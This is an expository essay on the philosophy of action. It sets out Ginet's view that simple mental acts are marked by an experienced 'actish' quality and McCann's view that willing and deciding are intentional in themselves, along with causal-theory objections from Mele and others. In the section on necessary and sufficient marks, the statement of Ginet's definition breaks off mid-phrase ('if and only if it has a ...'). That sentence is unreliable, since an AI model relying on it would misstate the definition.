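# Volitions as simple mental acts: Ginet's "actish" quality and McCann's intrinsic intentionality

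## Volitions and the problem of what makes an event an action

The philosophy of action studies what it is for someone to do something, as opposed to having something happen to them. In the stock example, a person raises an arm to hail a taxi, or the arm goes up because a doctor lifts it or a muscle goes into spasm. The movements may look alike. Ginet (2005), in the encyclopedia entry *Volition*, observes that a limb could even exert exactly the same force, through the same muscle contractions, without its owner voluntarily exerting that force. A full description of the arm will therefore not include what distinguishes raising it from its merely rising.

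The contrast also arises without bodily movement. A woman silently says "Tuesday" to herself to remember an appointment. An hour later, while she is washing up, "Tuesday" pops into her head. The word has gone through her mind both times, but she said it only the first time. Speaks (2009), in *Incompatibilism without agent causation*, uses such a pair to point to a difference in "feel" between doing something in one's mind and undergoing it.

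The easiest way to distinguish raising an arm from the arm merely rising is to say that a mind was behind only the first movement. This answer can't distinguish saying a word silently from having it come to mind unbidden, because both events are entirely mental. In the mental case, the difference must lie either in the event itself or in what caused it.

Carl Ginet begins *On Action* (1990) by listing things a person does, including slicing a melon, throwing a ball, mentally saying a word and mentally rotating an image. He contrasts these with sensations, desires, beliefs, sneezes, tremblings and "unbidden thoughts". He then asks for the "mark of action", the feature that distinguishes the first group from the second.

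Philosophers have not always counted inner speech as action. Antonia Peacocke, in *Mental Action*, recounts that Stuart Hampshire in 1959 thought mental action a "shadowy and parasitic" version of the outward kind, and that Irving Thalberg argued in 1978 that there are no good criteria for distinguishing mental actions from other mental events. Peacocke says the reality of mental action is no longer controversial, and Carruthers, in *Mental actions*, counts inner speech among the obvious cases that everyone can accept. Still, plenty of mental life plainly isn't action. When the visual system binds a colour and a shape into the look of one object, that is not something the person does. Galen Strawson argued in 2003 that even in thinking, the most anyone does is set the mind to a topic and wait for content to come. If he is right, the woman's part in "Tuesday" may be smaller than it seems.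 But turning one's mind to an appointment would still be something one does, unlike having an appointment come to mind unbidden.

### Basic actions and volitions

People do most things by doing something else. A householder alerts a burglar by turning on the light, turns on the light by pressing a switch, and presses the switch by moving a finger. (If she doesn't know the burglar is there, she alerts him unintentionally.) The series must end with a *basic action*, which a person does not do by doing another action. Donald Davidson thought that basic actions are bodily movements. "We never do more than move our bodies; the rest is up to nature", he wrote, in a passage George uses as an epigraph in *Action, Behavior, and Bodily Movement*.

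Ginet and Hugh McCann, who have worked out the rival view most fully, locate action one step further inward, in a mental act. Ginet starts from the example of opening a door by pushing it, which consists of the pushing plus the pushing's causing the door to open. He asks whether the pushing likewise divides into something the person does and an effect of it. The effect is the arm's exerting force, which could have happened without any voluntary exertion. Ginet says the person performs a mental act that causes the arm to exert that force, and he calls this act a volition, its traditional name.

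A *volition* is a mental act of willing, usually to exert or move one's body in some way now. The "now" distinguishes it from a decision. Ginet notes that a swimmer can decide all at once to swim another length, but she can only will each exertion as she makes it. Volition also differs from wanting, since someone can lie in bed for half an hour wanting to get up without willing anything. A volition can occur even when nothing moves, as when a sleeper wakes with a dead arm, tries to lift it, and finds it still on the mattress.

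The idea is old. David Hume, in a passage that George also quotes, held that by willing we move our limbs and call up new ideas in the mind, so his view covers both bodily and mental acts. Gilbert Ryle's attack in 1949 badly damaged the notion, and McCann, from the early 1970s, and Ginet were among those who revived it.

On these accounts, basic actions include volitions, decisions and saying a word to oneself. All of them are *simple mental events*, meaning that they do not consist of one mental event causing another. Saying "Tuesday" in one's head is simple in this sense, whereas calming oneself with memories of a beach is complex because it consists of a memory causing calm. A simple act need not be easy. Deciding to leave a job may be simple even if it takes a year to get round to. The website Information Philosopher quotes Ginet's thesis that every action "either is or begins with a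 causally simple mental action". Saying a word to oneself is such an action, and raising an arm begins with one.

### Two senses of "intentional"

Philosophers use the word "intentional" in two senses, and writers on volition sometimes use both within a single paragraph. In everyday English an intentional act is one that someone does on purpose, while in the philosophy of mind an intentional state is one that is about something. A belief that it is raining is intentional in the second sense because it is about the rain, but people rarely believe such a thing on purpose.

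Ginet's encyclopedia entry uses "intentional" in two senses within one paragraph, and a reader who assumes the same sense throughout will misread it. The entry first calls volition "an intentional mental occurrence", meaning that a volition is about something, namely exerting force with one's body in the immediate present. A few sentences later, Ginet imagines being sure that his arm is paralysed and trying to exert it anyway, to find out what trying in vain is like. If he were wrong about the paralysis, he would exert the arm "voluntarily but not intentionally", where "intentionally" means on purpose.

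McCann's position is easier to follow if *intentional* keeps its everyday meaning, on purpose, and *content* stands for what a mental state is about. Suppose that a man decides to sell his car. He thereby forms an intention whose content is selling the car. McCann holds that he also means to make that very decision, so the deciding is itself intentional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, McCann thinks the deciding is intentional because of the nature of deciding, not because of the content of the intention about the car or a second intention alongside it.

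### Causal history or intrinsic character

An *intrinsic* feature is one that something has in itself, whatever its causes, effects or surroundings. A banknote's size and colours are intrinsic to it, but its being genuine is not, because a perfect forgery could match it in every physical detail and still have been printed on the wrong press. Theories of action disagree about whether being an act is intrinsic to an event, like a note's size, or depends on where the event came from, like a note's being genuine.

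According to the *causal theory of action*, an event is an action because the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions caused it in the right way. The arm's going up is the hailing of a taxi because it was caused by the person's desire for a taxi and belief that a raised arm would stop one. The spasm had no such cause. Similarly, an intention to fix the day in memory produced the first "Tuesday", while some stray association produced the second. The theory explains action using the ordinary causation between events that we already need to explain the rest of nature, and it gives a definite account of what a person's control over her actions consists in. It also explains how a person's reasons account for what she does, since they are among the causes. Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons and Causes" did most to revive the theory after a period in which many philosophers thought that reasons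 could not be causes, as the abstract of *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts. It has remained the majority view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes explanation by events of this kind as "by far the most widely accepted" framework in the field.

Thoughts are an awkward case for the causal theory, though. If silently saying "Tuesday" is an action because an intention to say "Tuesday" caused it, the word seems to have been in the person's mind before she said it. Decisions are a harder case, because nobody first intends to decide to sell the car and then decides to sell it. Alfred Mele, a leading defender of the theory, replies that a person who deliberates intends to settle what to do, and that this intention is enough to make her deciding an action, whatever she decides. This seems a fair reply for decisions that end deliberation, but it fits less well when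 someone decides instantly, with no question open beforehand.

Other critics object that the theory leaves out the person. If beliefs and desires do all the causing, Wallace asks in *Agency*, "Where did the agent go?" Some philosophers, including Timothy O'Connor, respond with *agent causation*, the view that the cause is the person as such, over and above any event in the person. This view differs greatly from Davidson's, but it still holds that an event is an act because of what caused it.

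Ginet and McCann reject causal origin of either kind as the mark of action. They hold that volitions and decisions are acts, in the encyclopedia's phrase, "in virtue of their intrinsic properties", but they disagree about which properties. Ginet appeals to experience, meaning what it is like to be in a mental state, such as tasting coffee or having a tickle in the throat. A mental act feels to the person as if she were making it happen, and he calls this its "actish" quality. McCann holds that willing and deciding are spontaneous and are intentional by their own nature.

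Ginet and McCann both hold that a volition is an act because of its intrinsic character, which leaves open whether anything caused it. They still give causation a role in bodily action, since raising an arm consists of a volition's causing the arm to go up. Ginet also holds that a *free* action must have no cause, but he offers this as a condition on freedom, in addition to what makes the event an action. Their shared view implies that mental events that are exactly alike in themselves are either all acts or all not acts. If two silent utterances of "Tuesday" are exactly alike in themselves, including how they feel, but one is produced by an intention and the other by a chance association, a causal theorist can count only the first as an act, while Ginet and McCann must classify them the same way.

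Ginet and McCann have a strong motive for locating what makes an event an action in the event itself, because doing so lets them answer Ryle's regress argument. Ryle argued that if a movement is an action only because an act of will produced it, then that act of will, being an action too, must be produced by another act of will, and so on without end. The regress depends on the assumption that every act gets its status as an act from an earlier one. If a volition is an act by its own nature, it needs no earlier act. This reply works logically, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency concedes that Ryle's objection arguably begs the question. The entry adds that most philosophers are unmoved because the reply seems to take as basic what they wanted explained, namely what a person's control over an act consists in. Causal theorists also escape the regress, by ending the series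 in beliefs and desires, which are not acts, so the regress alone cannot decide between volitional and causal theories.

### Necessary and sufficient marks

A mark of action can be necessary for being an action, sufficient for it, or both. Being a mammal is necessary for being a dog but not sufficient, since cats are also mammals. Being a poodle is sufficient but not necessary. A critic can refute the claim that a mark is necessary by finding an action that lacks it, and the claim that it is sufficient by finding something that has it but is not an action.

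The best-known objection to the causal theory, which comes from Davidson himself, is that an agent's intention can cause a movement without making it an action. A climber is holding another man on a rope and intends to rid himself of the weight and danger by loosening his grip. The intention so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His intention has caused the movement he meant to make, but the loosening is not something he does. Causal theorists reply that the intention did not cause the movement "in the right way", and they then have to explain what the right way is. Peacocke, who rejects the causal theory, thinks it unclear how they could. Opponents also deny that causation by a reason or intention is necessary for action, holding that a person can start to act for no reason and with no prior intention.

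Ginet holds that a simple mental event is an action "if and only if it has a ...", where "phenomenal" means that the quality consists in what the event is like for the person. This "actish" quality is thus both necessary and sufficient. The claim covers only simple mental events, so a reflex kick with no feel of doing is not a counterexample. Neither is the arm's motion in an ordinary arm-raising, since the raising gets its status as an action from the volition it begins with. A counterexample would have to be a simple mental event that feels actish but is not an act, or an act that neither has the feel nor begins with anything that has it.

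If Ginet's actish feel is necessary for a simple mental act, a creature without experience performs none. Since every action is or begins with such an act, the creature never acts, however purposeful its movements look. If the feel is only sufficient, nothing follows about whether the creature can act. McCann's marks exclude the creature only if being spontaneous, or being intentional by nature, also requires experience.

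## Ginet's view that a mental act is marked by how it feels

Ginet's example of a simple mental act is silently saying "Shucks!" to oneself. Suppose a man does this after dropping an egg, and the next day the same word drifts through his mind while he is waiting for a bus. Ginet would say that the man performed a mental act only the first time, and that the difference lies in what each event was like for him.

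Ginet (1997), in *Freedom, Responsibility, and Agency*, describes the feel of acting by reporting how his own volitions seem to him. A volition seems to be something that "does not just happen to me" and "does not occur unbidden". It is "as if I make it occur", and as if he settles exactly when it happens and what form it takes. Mentally saying "Shucks!" as an egg hits the floor has the same feel. It seems to the man who says it that he settles when the word comes and that it is "Shucks!" rather than something stronger.

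Baker (2019), in *Action as Essential Metaphysical Dependence*, quotes Ginet as calling this quality "actish" only "for lack of a better term". Ginet nevertheless bases his definition of action on it, holding that a simple mental event is an act if and only if it has the actish quality. The definition does not mention desires, intentions or reasons, so if the man says "Shucks!" to himself for no reason, he has still acted.

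People do most things without noticing any such feel, but Ginet thinks it can be present unnoticed. In *Volition* he compares trying out an unfamiliar dance step, when he attends closely to his left leg, with moving the same leg on a walk, when he may not notice it at all. He thinks the walking step is still far more like the dance step than like the kick that follows a tap below the kneecap, because the kick does not seem to be something he determines. The absence of the sense of making a movement happen would be more noticeable than its presence. Ginet adds that a much longer step would have changed his experience, whether or not he was attending to it.

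On Ginet's view, an act must have the actish quality, but the person need not notice it. This makes his criterion more plausible for habitual actions but harder to test, because someone who reports no feel of acting may have overlooked it.

### What "as if" takes back

Ginet denies that anyone is the agent-cause of an act, though he deliberately uses the language of agent causation in the phrase "I make it occur". He calls his description "agent-causation talk radically qualified by 'as if'". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he stresses that the description is metaphorical and that the experience does not literally represent the person as bringing the event about.

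Ginet needs this qualification because an experience that represents something can be wrong. A straight stick half under water looks bent, which is an illusion. If the experience of saying "Shucks!" literally represented the man as agent-cause of the word, then on Ginet's own view it would be an illusion too, and so would the experience of every other act. Treating "as if I make it occur" as a metaphor avoids this. People can call a pain stabbing without believing in a knife, and a doctor still understands which kind of pain they mean. Ginet's phrase is supposed to identify the experience of acting in the same way.

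Ginet has no literal description of the feeling to offer instead. He can only point to pairs of cases, such as the two occurrences of "Shucks!", and hope that readers recognise the difference from their own experience. Botham reports in *Free Will* that Ginet concedes that his opponents who believe in agent causation could take the feeling at face value, as a perception of something real. Ginet thinks this is why agent causation appeals to people before they reflect on it.

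### From a volition to an open door

Opening a door is not a simple mental event, so Ginet's definition needs a second clause. In the clause Baker quotes from *On Action*, an event is also an action if it consists in something being caused by a simple mental event that has the actish quality.

Suppose a woman opens a heavy door by pushing it. Her action begins with a volition, in which she wills to exert a certain force in a certain direction with her arm and hand. The volition causes her arm and hand to exert that force, and her pushing consists of the volition plus its causing this exertion. The force then causes the door to open, and her opening the door consists of the pushing plus this further effect. Taken alone, neither her arm's exerting force nor the door's swinging open is something she does. These effects belong to her actions because her volition produced them.

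This construction also covers failures. If the door is locked, the woman pushes it but doesn't open it. If her arm has gone dead, she only wills to push. In both cases she has done something, and Ginet can say exactly what. Her actions can also include effects she didn't foresee. If the draught from the door wakes a baby she didn't know was there, she has woken the baby, though not intentionally.

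A volition is only one kind of simple mental act. In "Voluntary Exertion of the Body", the second chapter of *On Action* (1990), Ginet imagines a person whose brain is directly connected to a door, so that the door opens whenever she mentally says "Open sesame!". She can open it without exerting her body or willing to exert it. Her action consists of silently saying the words plus the effect of saying them. If Ginet is right about this case, it is a counterexample to Davidson's claim that we never do more than move our bodies.

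For Ginet, whether she opens the door also depends on whether the mental event has the actish quality. Suppose "Open sesame!" comes into her head unbidden, as a line from a half-remembered story, and the door swings open. The words, the connection and the result are the same as before, but Ginet must say that she has not opened the door, because no act of hers started the process. A causal theorist could agree, but explain this by the lack of a suitable intention behind the words.

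People without special wiring can also affect their bodies by purely mental acts. Ginet mentions that someone can produce sexual arousal by forming the right images. Saying "Shucks!" to oneself may also affect the body, but it need not affect anything, and no bodily event is part of what it is to say a word silently. Ginet still focuses mostly on voluntary exertions of the body, because he thinks that these and the actions people do by means of them make up most of the actions we have occasion to talk about.

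### What a volition is a volition to do

According to *Volition*, the woman's experience of pushing the door has two parts. She perceives her arm exerting force, and she does so directly, without looking at the arm or feeling it with her other hand. It also seems to her that she is making the exertion happen. Ginet identifies the volition with this second, nonperceptual part, which makes the exertion seem voluntary. The volition is therefore part of the experience of exerting, not a separate inner push that comes before it and sets it off.

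Ginet supports the division by arguing that each part can occur without the other. A person whose arm is paralysed and anaesthetised may seem to herself to be exerting it while feeling no exertion. In principle, one could produce this experience by blocking the nerve signals from the arm and leaving those to it intact. Conversely, if her perceptual system received the signals that normally accompany a voluntary push while she was not trying to do anything, she would feel her arm pushing but have no sense that she was pushing with it.

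Ginet says that both experiences occasionally occur, though he describes no experiment. If he is right, feeling one's limb at work is not the whole experience of moving it. The rest might be an act, but it might also be an awareness of an act, or of an intention already at work, and Ginet needs further argument to rule these out.

Ginet also identifies the volition with *trying*. When the woman wills to push, she is trying to make her arm exert force, and if she succeeds, her trying causes the exertion. He therefore needs no further event of trying between the volition and the exertion.

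The content of a volition is narrow. The woman intends to open the door, and she may intend to move her arm forward half a metre, but Ginet holds that she wills neither. Movement takes time, and a volition concerns only the present moment, so at any instant she can will only a certain force in a certain direction. Paraphrased, Ginet's formula for the content is that this very willing cause body part *B* to exert force of degree *F* in direction *D*.

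*F* and *D* stand for ranges. When someone starts to move a lever, the force could have differed slightly, by an amount a precise instrument would detect, and still have been what she willed. Ginet suggests that people gain finer control over their bodies partly by learning to will within narrower ranges. If so, a beginning pianist who cannot play softly may not yet be able to will a light enough touch.

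The formula includes the words "this very willing" because the woman wills to push with her arm, not just that her arm push. Suppose that just as she wills to push, an electric current makes her arm exert exactly the force she had in mind. Her arm has done what she wanted, but what she willed has not happened, because her willing did not cause the force.

The content of the woman's volition literally represents her willing as causing the exertion of her arm. The "as if" in Ginet's description of the actish quality concerns a different relation, between the woman and the volition itself. She seems to make the volition occur, but Ginet refuses to read this as causation.

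Because a volition is confined to the present moment, a person who is moving must keep willing. Ginet compares volition to steering a car with a wheel, rather than to pressing buttons that set off fixed patterns of movement. "Volitions do not plan at all", he writes. "They execute (or try to execute)." The woman intends her arm to take a certain course, and at each point she wills whatever force will keep it on that course, guided by what she sees and feels.

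Practised movements seem to be a problem for this view, since a typist does not appear to steer each finger. Ginet allows that a mental trigger may start a familiar sequence, but he says that the volitional activity is part of what the trigger sets off. This reply gives him a way to keep his account, but it means that much of the typist's willing must happen without the typist's attention.

A volition has both its content and its actish quality intrinsically. A volition to push with the arm doesn't get its content from causing the arm to push, so a sleeper whose arm has gone dead still wills to lift that arm and not some other part of his body. In a 1979 book, Lawrence Davis used "volition" quite differently. As Ginet describes his view, a volition is a subconscious process that causes both the bodily exertion and the agent's belief that she is acting. Davis defined this process by its function,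 so it need not be part of anyone's experience, and a being with no experience might have volitions in his sense but could not have them in Ginet's.

### Acts that are not free

The actish quality determines whether a simple mental event is an act, but not whether the act is free. Ginet is an *incompatibilist*, meaning he thinks an act cannot be free if earlier events causally necessitated it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a further condition, that the person not be subject to an irresistible compulsion. Ginet writes that an event's having the actish quality "entails nothing either way" about whether earlier events necessitated it.

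Suppose that the state of the man's brain when he dropped the egg, together with the laws of nature, made it certain that he would say "Shucks!" to himself. The word would still have seemed to be his doing, so on Ginet's criterion he would still have said it, though not freely. As Baker points out, on this account people in a completely deterministic world would still act, although none of their actions would be free.

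It follows that people cannot tell from the actish quality alone whether they are free. The man's experience could be exactly the same whether or not earlier events necessitated his saying the word. He may be able to tell by introspection that he is acting, but he would have to know about the causes to tell that he is acting freely. This is a modest claim about the experience of acting for a believer in free will, since many people take that experience as their evidence that they are free.

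Ginet holds that a person determines a simple mental event if it has the actish quality and earlier events did not determine it. He calls this combined view *simple indeterminism*. He thinks the person controls such an event just by being its subject, without having to cause it.

Stewart Goetz, another noncausal theorist, connects action and freedom more closely than Ginet does. He holds that a mental act is the exercise of a mental power, and that nothing can cause such an exercise. Botham objects that if Goetz is right, nobody in a deterministic world would ever perform a mental act, even if their experience were just like ours. Botham thinks something could surely cause a person to deliberate or concentrate. Ginet avoids this objection because he lets an event count as an act whatever caused it. He can therefore accept that people act without first knowing whether the world is deterministic.

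### Why Ginet looks for the mark in experience

Ginet reaches the actish quality by elimination. According to Baker's reconstruction of the opening chapter of *On Action*, Ginet begins with the theory that an event is an action if a suitable desire or intention, together with a belief, caused it. He objects that he has often crossed his legs for no particular reason. He had no prior motive for crossing them, yet "it was an action if anything is".

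A causal theorist might answer that the desire or intention can accompany the action rather than precede it. Ginet then returns to the example of a woman who wrongly thinks her arm is paralysed and tries, on a whim, to exert it. She moves the arm without intending or desiring to.

These examples count less against causal theories of action than Ginet hopes. The woman with the supposedly paralysed arm has no intention to move it, but she does intend to try, and a causal theorist can say that this intention makes her trying an action. Leg-crossing is harder to explain this way, but someone who crosses his legs for no further purpose may still intend to cross them, perhaps only at the moment he does it. The examples show that an action needs no prior motive and no intention to do exactly what one does, but a causal theory with weaker requirements could still be true.

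More generally, Ginet finds it puzzling that something outside an event should make it an action, since he would expect the difference to lie in the event itself. Baker sees no obvious reason to expect this, because many things are what they are through their relations to other things. In Baker's example, a piece of paper is money because of such relations, which are essential to its being money but not intrinsic to the paper. Baker suspects that Ginet has confused what is *essential* to action with what is *intrinsic* to it.

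Ginet next considers the idea that an action consists in a person's causing something. The causing, which marks the action as an action, is then part of the action itself. This works well for the woman's opening the door, since she causes it to open by pushing. But the pushing, and the willing with which it begins, must also be actions, and it is less clear what she causes in those cases and how.

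One proposal is that a person causes an effect whenever an event involving her causes it. Ginet replies with a case in which someone shoves him into a bookshelf and it falls over. His hitting the shelf causes it to fall, but knocking it over is not his act. The theorist could exclude such cases by requiring that the event be a trying. But trying is itself something a person does, so it would require a further trying, and so on. Ginet uses this argument, which resembles Ryle's regress, to support his own view. The series can end only if at least one kind of act does not get its status as an act from the person's causing something.

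Agent causation would also end the series, since on that view the person causes the volition directly. Ginet has two objections to it, one of which he takes from C. D. Broad, who argued in 1952 that citing a person as the cause of an event cannot explain its timing. The woman at the door was there both before and after she willed to push, so the mere fact that she caused the volition does not explain why she willed at that moment and not ten seconds earlier.

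The objection is a little awkward for Ginet, because on his account no earlier event determines when a free volition will occur. He can answer that he never offered a cause to explain the timing, whereas the agent-causal theorist offered one that explains too little.

Ginet's other objection to agent causation appeals to experience. If agent causation were correct, a simple mental act would contain a mental event and a causal relation between that event and the person. Ginet asks his readers to think of the number five and compare this with having it come to mind unbidden. He does not find this two-part structure in the act of thinking of the number, which does not seem to be the unbidden event with a relation added. The two events differ in their own quality, and this is how a person tells them apart, without having to find out what caused them.

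Ginet's best reason for making the mark an experienced one is that people usually know at once, without evidence about their own brains, whether they brought a number to mind or it just occurred to them. A theory that places the difference in causal history has to explain how they know this so easily. Ginet's theory needs no further explanation, because the feature that makes the event an act is one they are already aware of in having the experience. The same feature covers silent speech, bodily exertion, and acts that someone performs for no reason.

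But Ginet infers what makes something an act from how people recognise their own acts, and the two can differ. People can tell by the smell that milk has gone sour, although the smell is not what makes it sour. A causal theorist could accept everything Ginet reports about the number five and still hold that the feel is a reliable sign of the right kind of cause.

One can agree with Ginet that the mark of a mental act must be intrinsic without agreeing that it is a feel. Goetz denies that every mental act has such a feel, and identifies the act with the exercise of a power. Ginet considers McCann's account of volition nearly the same as his own, with the "minor" difference that for McCann a person who wills an exertion also intends it. On McCann's view, the woman who tries to exert an arm she believes is paralysed intends to exert it.

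## McCann's view that willing and deciding are intentional in themselves

McCann, like Ginet, concluded that bodily action begins in the mind. Ginet argued for this by comparing how mental events feel to the person who has them, whereas McCann asked what a person has done when something prevents her body from moving. He made the argument in "Volition and Basic Action" (1974) and "Trying, Paralysis, and Volition" (1975). McCann (1998) later combined a defence of volitions with a theory of intention and freedom in *The Works of Agency*, which collects essays from twenty-five years of work.

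### From a bound finger to an act of willing

In a 2002 review of *The Works of Agency*, Duncan explains the argument using the assassination of Abraham Lincoln. John Wilkes Booth killed Lincoln by shooting him, shot him by pulling a trigger, and pulled the trigger by moving his finger. For Davidson, moving the finger would be the basic action. But suppose something had unexpectedly bound Booth's finger when he tried to pull. He would have exerted his finger against the binding without moving it, and he would have noticed the exertion because no movement followed. McCann infers that people normally move a finger by exerting it, in which case moving it is not a basic action.

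Exertion can fail too. If the nerves to Booth's hand had stopped working, his muscles would not have contracted, yet he would have done more than stand there holding a pistol. McCann holds that he would have willed to exert his finger. It is hard to describe a further act by which Booth wills, one that he could perform even if the willing failed to occur. If a man on a high diving board cannot bring himself to jump, it seems more natural to say that he wants to will the jump, or urges himself on, than that he tries to will it and fails.

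The bound finger shows that a person can exert without moving, but it doesn't follow that exerting is a separate step when the finger moves freely. A critic can say that Booth ordinarily just moves his finger, and that a bare exertion occurs only when this goes wrong, much as a stumble occurs only when walking goes wrong. McCann therefore has to show that the successful case contains the same act as the failure, and he uses paralysis to argue for this.

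McCann also treats willing as the stopping point, to avoid a regress like Ryle's. According to Duncan, McCann classes willing as a kind of thought and holds that thought ends the regress. But being a thought can't be enough to end it, since some thoughts come unbidden, as when the word "Tuesday" comes into a woman's head while she is washing up. McCann needs the stronger claim that willing never comes to anyone unbidden.

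Volitions also help McCann with cases like Davidson's climber. In Duncan's version, Booth has Lincoln in his sights when his desire to shoot shocks him, his muscles clench, and the gun goes off. McCann can say that Booth willed no exertion at that moment.

This is an advantage, but a limited one. When Booth does fire on purpose, his willing still has to cause the exertion, and a willing could presumably startle someone just as a desire can. Adams and Mele report in *The Intention/Volition Debate* that Ginet addressed this difficulty by requiring the volition to cause the exertion through a standing mechanism that reliably matches the exertion to what the person willed. They reply that if this requirement works, a causal theorist can impose it on an intention to act now.

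### The patient whose limb stays still

The best-known medical case comes from William James's *The Principles of Psychology*, which quotes the French physician Landry on a patient who had lost the feeling in his limbs. When Landry prevented a movement the patient meant to make, the patient did not notice and supposed that the limb had reached the intended position.

Landry's patient shows less than McCann needs, because his muscles may have strained against the doctor's grip. Paralysis is a better test because no muscle contracts, so whatever the patient does in trying to move involves at most brain activity. *Trying and mental causation* reports that people with a recently paralysed or amputated limb sometimes say they can still try to move it. Some don't know about the loss and think they are moving the limb. When they learn that nothing moved, they insist that they at least tried.

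McCann takes a paralyzed patient's attempts to raise his arm as evidence that volitions occur whenever people move their bodies in the normal way. The patient has plainly done something. A doctor can ask him to do it again, and he can keep it up for a few seconds and then stop, as he could with any other attempt. McCann argues that trying has substantially the same features here as in less disputed cases, and that it is generally present when people act on purpose. If so, a healthy person who raises her arm performs the same act as the patient, and the only difference is that her arm goes up. McCann also thinks that real cases of paralysis make it harder to dismiss volition as an invention of philosophers.

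Adams and Mele accept that people try to act, but don't accept that they also perform a separate act of willing. They argue that intention, trying and information feedback together fill the main roles philosophers have given to volition. On this analysis, Landry's patient intends to move his limb now and tries to move it. Because no information comes back from the limb, he doesn't find out that he has failed. A separate act of willing seems to explain nothing more.

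Part of this dispute is about words, since Ginet identifies the volition with the trying. The substantive disagreement is about whether the trying is an act by its own nature or because an intention caused it. Cases of paralysis can't settle this, because the patient presumably also intended to move his limb.

*Acting, Willing and Trying* (1986), a dissertation, rejects the inner act and identifies trying to move one's body with the movement one performs. This works well when the arm goes up, but when a paralysed patient tries to raise his arm, there is no movement to identify with his trying. A defender of this view could say that the patient only believes he tried, but that is hard to accept, since he may have made a considerable effort. The paralysis cases give McCann good evidence that trying can be purely mental, but he needs a different argument to show what makes it an act.

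### Why deciding needs no intention to decide

McCann bases his argument on the act of deciding. In "Intrinsic Intentionality" (1986), he objects to theories on which an act is intentional only because of its relation to the agent's earlier states. Some of these theories reduce intention to a combination of desire and belief, while others treat it as a distinct state. Both work best for planned acts. For example, if a woman intends on Monday to post a letter and does so on Tuesday, her act is intentional because she is carrying out her intention.

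If the deciding of the man who decides to sell his car is intentional only because of a prior intention, he must have intended to decide to sell it. But then he seems to have already settled on selling it, so he has nothing left to decide. It is also unclear how he acquired the earlier intention. If he acquired it by deciding, that decision would need a prior intention of its own.

Yet people plainly decide on purpose. McCann concludes that the intentionality of deciding does not come from anything earlier. *Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd, 2014) quotes McCann's claim that this intentionality is "a nonrelational and essential feature of the act of deciding itself". McCann uses "nonrelational" to mean that the feature does not consist in a connection with some other state, and "essential" to mean that nothing could be a decision without it.

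Mele disputes the claim that someone who intends to decide to do something has already decided to do it, and exceptions seem possible. Suppose an eccentric offers the man a thousand pounds for deciding at noon to sell his car, and does not care whether he sells it. At eleven, the man may intend to make that decision without yet intending to sell. But people rarely decide in such circumstances, and McCann's argument requires only the weaker claim that ordinary decisions are intentional and do not follow an intention to make that particular decision.

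McCann writes that when he decides, "I intend to decide exactly as I do." He means that intending the decision is part of making it. A woman playing darts can aim at the twenty and hit the five, because her aiming is separate from the dart's landing. But she can't intend to choose Friday for a dentist's appointment and find that she has decided on Thursday. She might say "Thursday" by mistake, but that would be a slip of the tongue, not a decision.

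McCann makes the same point in "On When the Will Is Free", an essay in Holmström-Hintikka and Tuomela's *Contemporary Action Theory* (1997), where he writes that "there is no such thing as accidentally or inadvertently deciding". This seems right, but it doesn't support everything he concludes from it. Nobody can lie accidentally either, because we call a statement a lie only if the speaker meant to deceive someone. We don't conclude that lying is intentional by its own nature, whatever the speaker's other mental states. Similarly, we might call acquiring an intention a decision only if it came about in the right way, and otherwise say that the person found herself with a new intention. Baker suspected Ginet of confusing what is essential to action with what is intrinsic to it, and McCann's argument is open to the same suspicion.

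McCann also holds that deciding would be intentional even without a motive. Peter van Inwagen had described a professor whose colleague asks him to lie about another member of the department. The professor thinks the lie indefensible and has no desire to tell it, and van Inwagen claimed that it is absolutely impossible for him to tell it. McCann disagreed in a 1997 essay. He thinks it would be contradictory to say that the professor decided on something that had never entered his mind, or that he decided rationally without a reason. But he finds no contradiction in saying that the professor decided to lie without a motive. Such a decision would be senseless, but the professor would still have meant to make it.

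### Mele's causal account of deciding

Mele agrees with McCann about what deciding is, and in *Deciding* (2021) describes it as a momentary mental action of forming an intention. A man who decides to sell his car forms the intention to sell it in deciding, not afterward. Mele also agrees that people rarely intend in advance to decide in a particular way. But he explains why the decision is intentional by appealing to a different kind of intention, an intention to decide *what to do*.

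Suppose the man has wondered for weeks whether to sell the car, repair it or leave it in the garage. This evening he intends to settle the matter, so he goes over the costs again and decides to sell. On Mele's account, his decision is intentional partly because his intention to settle the matter helped to cause it, even though he never intended to decide to sell. Mele therefore treats ordinary decisions as counterexamples to the principle that people do something intentionally only if they intend to do it. McCann can keep the principle for decisions because he holds that the man does intend to decide to sell.

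Mele's account has the advantage of treating decisions like other actions. Intentions help to produce bodily actions, and it would be surprising if they had no such role in deciding. The account can also explain when people decide. The man decides this evening rather than next month because this evening he intended to settle the question.

McCann's account is less successful at explaining how the man's intention bears on what he decides. Shepherd compares decisions with a shot by the basketball player Magic Johnson in the 1987 NBA Finals. As Johnson drove towards the basket to make a hook shot, he knew what success would look like, so his intention could guide his movements. A few seconds earlier, he had faced a choice about whether to shoot from further out. An intention to decide what to do could not guide him to one option over the other. Shepherd borrows Jenann Ismael's comparison to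 trying to follow a path in the sand that one's own footsteps are making. He allows that the intention may restrict the choice to a few options, but the person still has to choose among them. He thinks McCann's account leaves control over decisions as mysterious as before.

Heeney (2024), in *Deciding Under a Description*, presents a related difficulty as a dilemma. The man decides to sell because the repairs would cost more than the car is worth. His wish to settle the matter gives him a reason to decide something, but not to decide on selling in particular. Mele could attribute to him a more specific attitude that connects deciding with the options before him, but that account would not cover people who decide to do something without considering any alternative, as people sometimes do. Heeney directs this argument at any view on which an attitude towards deciding makes a decision intentional.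 It gives some support to McCann's search for a different source of a decision's intentionality, though not necessarily to the source he proposes.

Another problem is that a toddler can decide to wear her red boots before she has the concept of a decision, and without that concept she can hardly intend to decide what to wear. This seems to count against Mele, who has since left open whether someone can decide what to do without intending to decide. It may also count against McCann, because on his account the toddler intends to decide on the boots. He can answer only if this intending requires no thought about deciding and is just her settling on the boots on purpose. That answer fits his claim that the intending is not a separate state, but it makes the claim harder to distinguish from simply saying that she decided on purpose.

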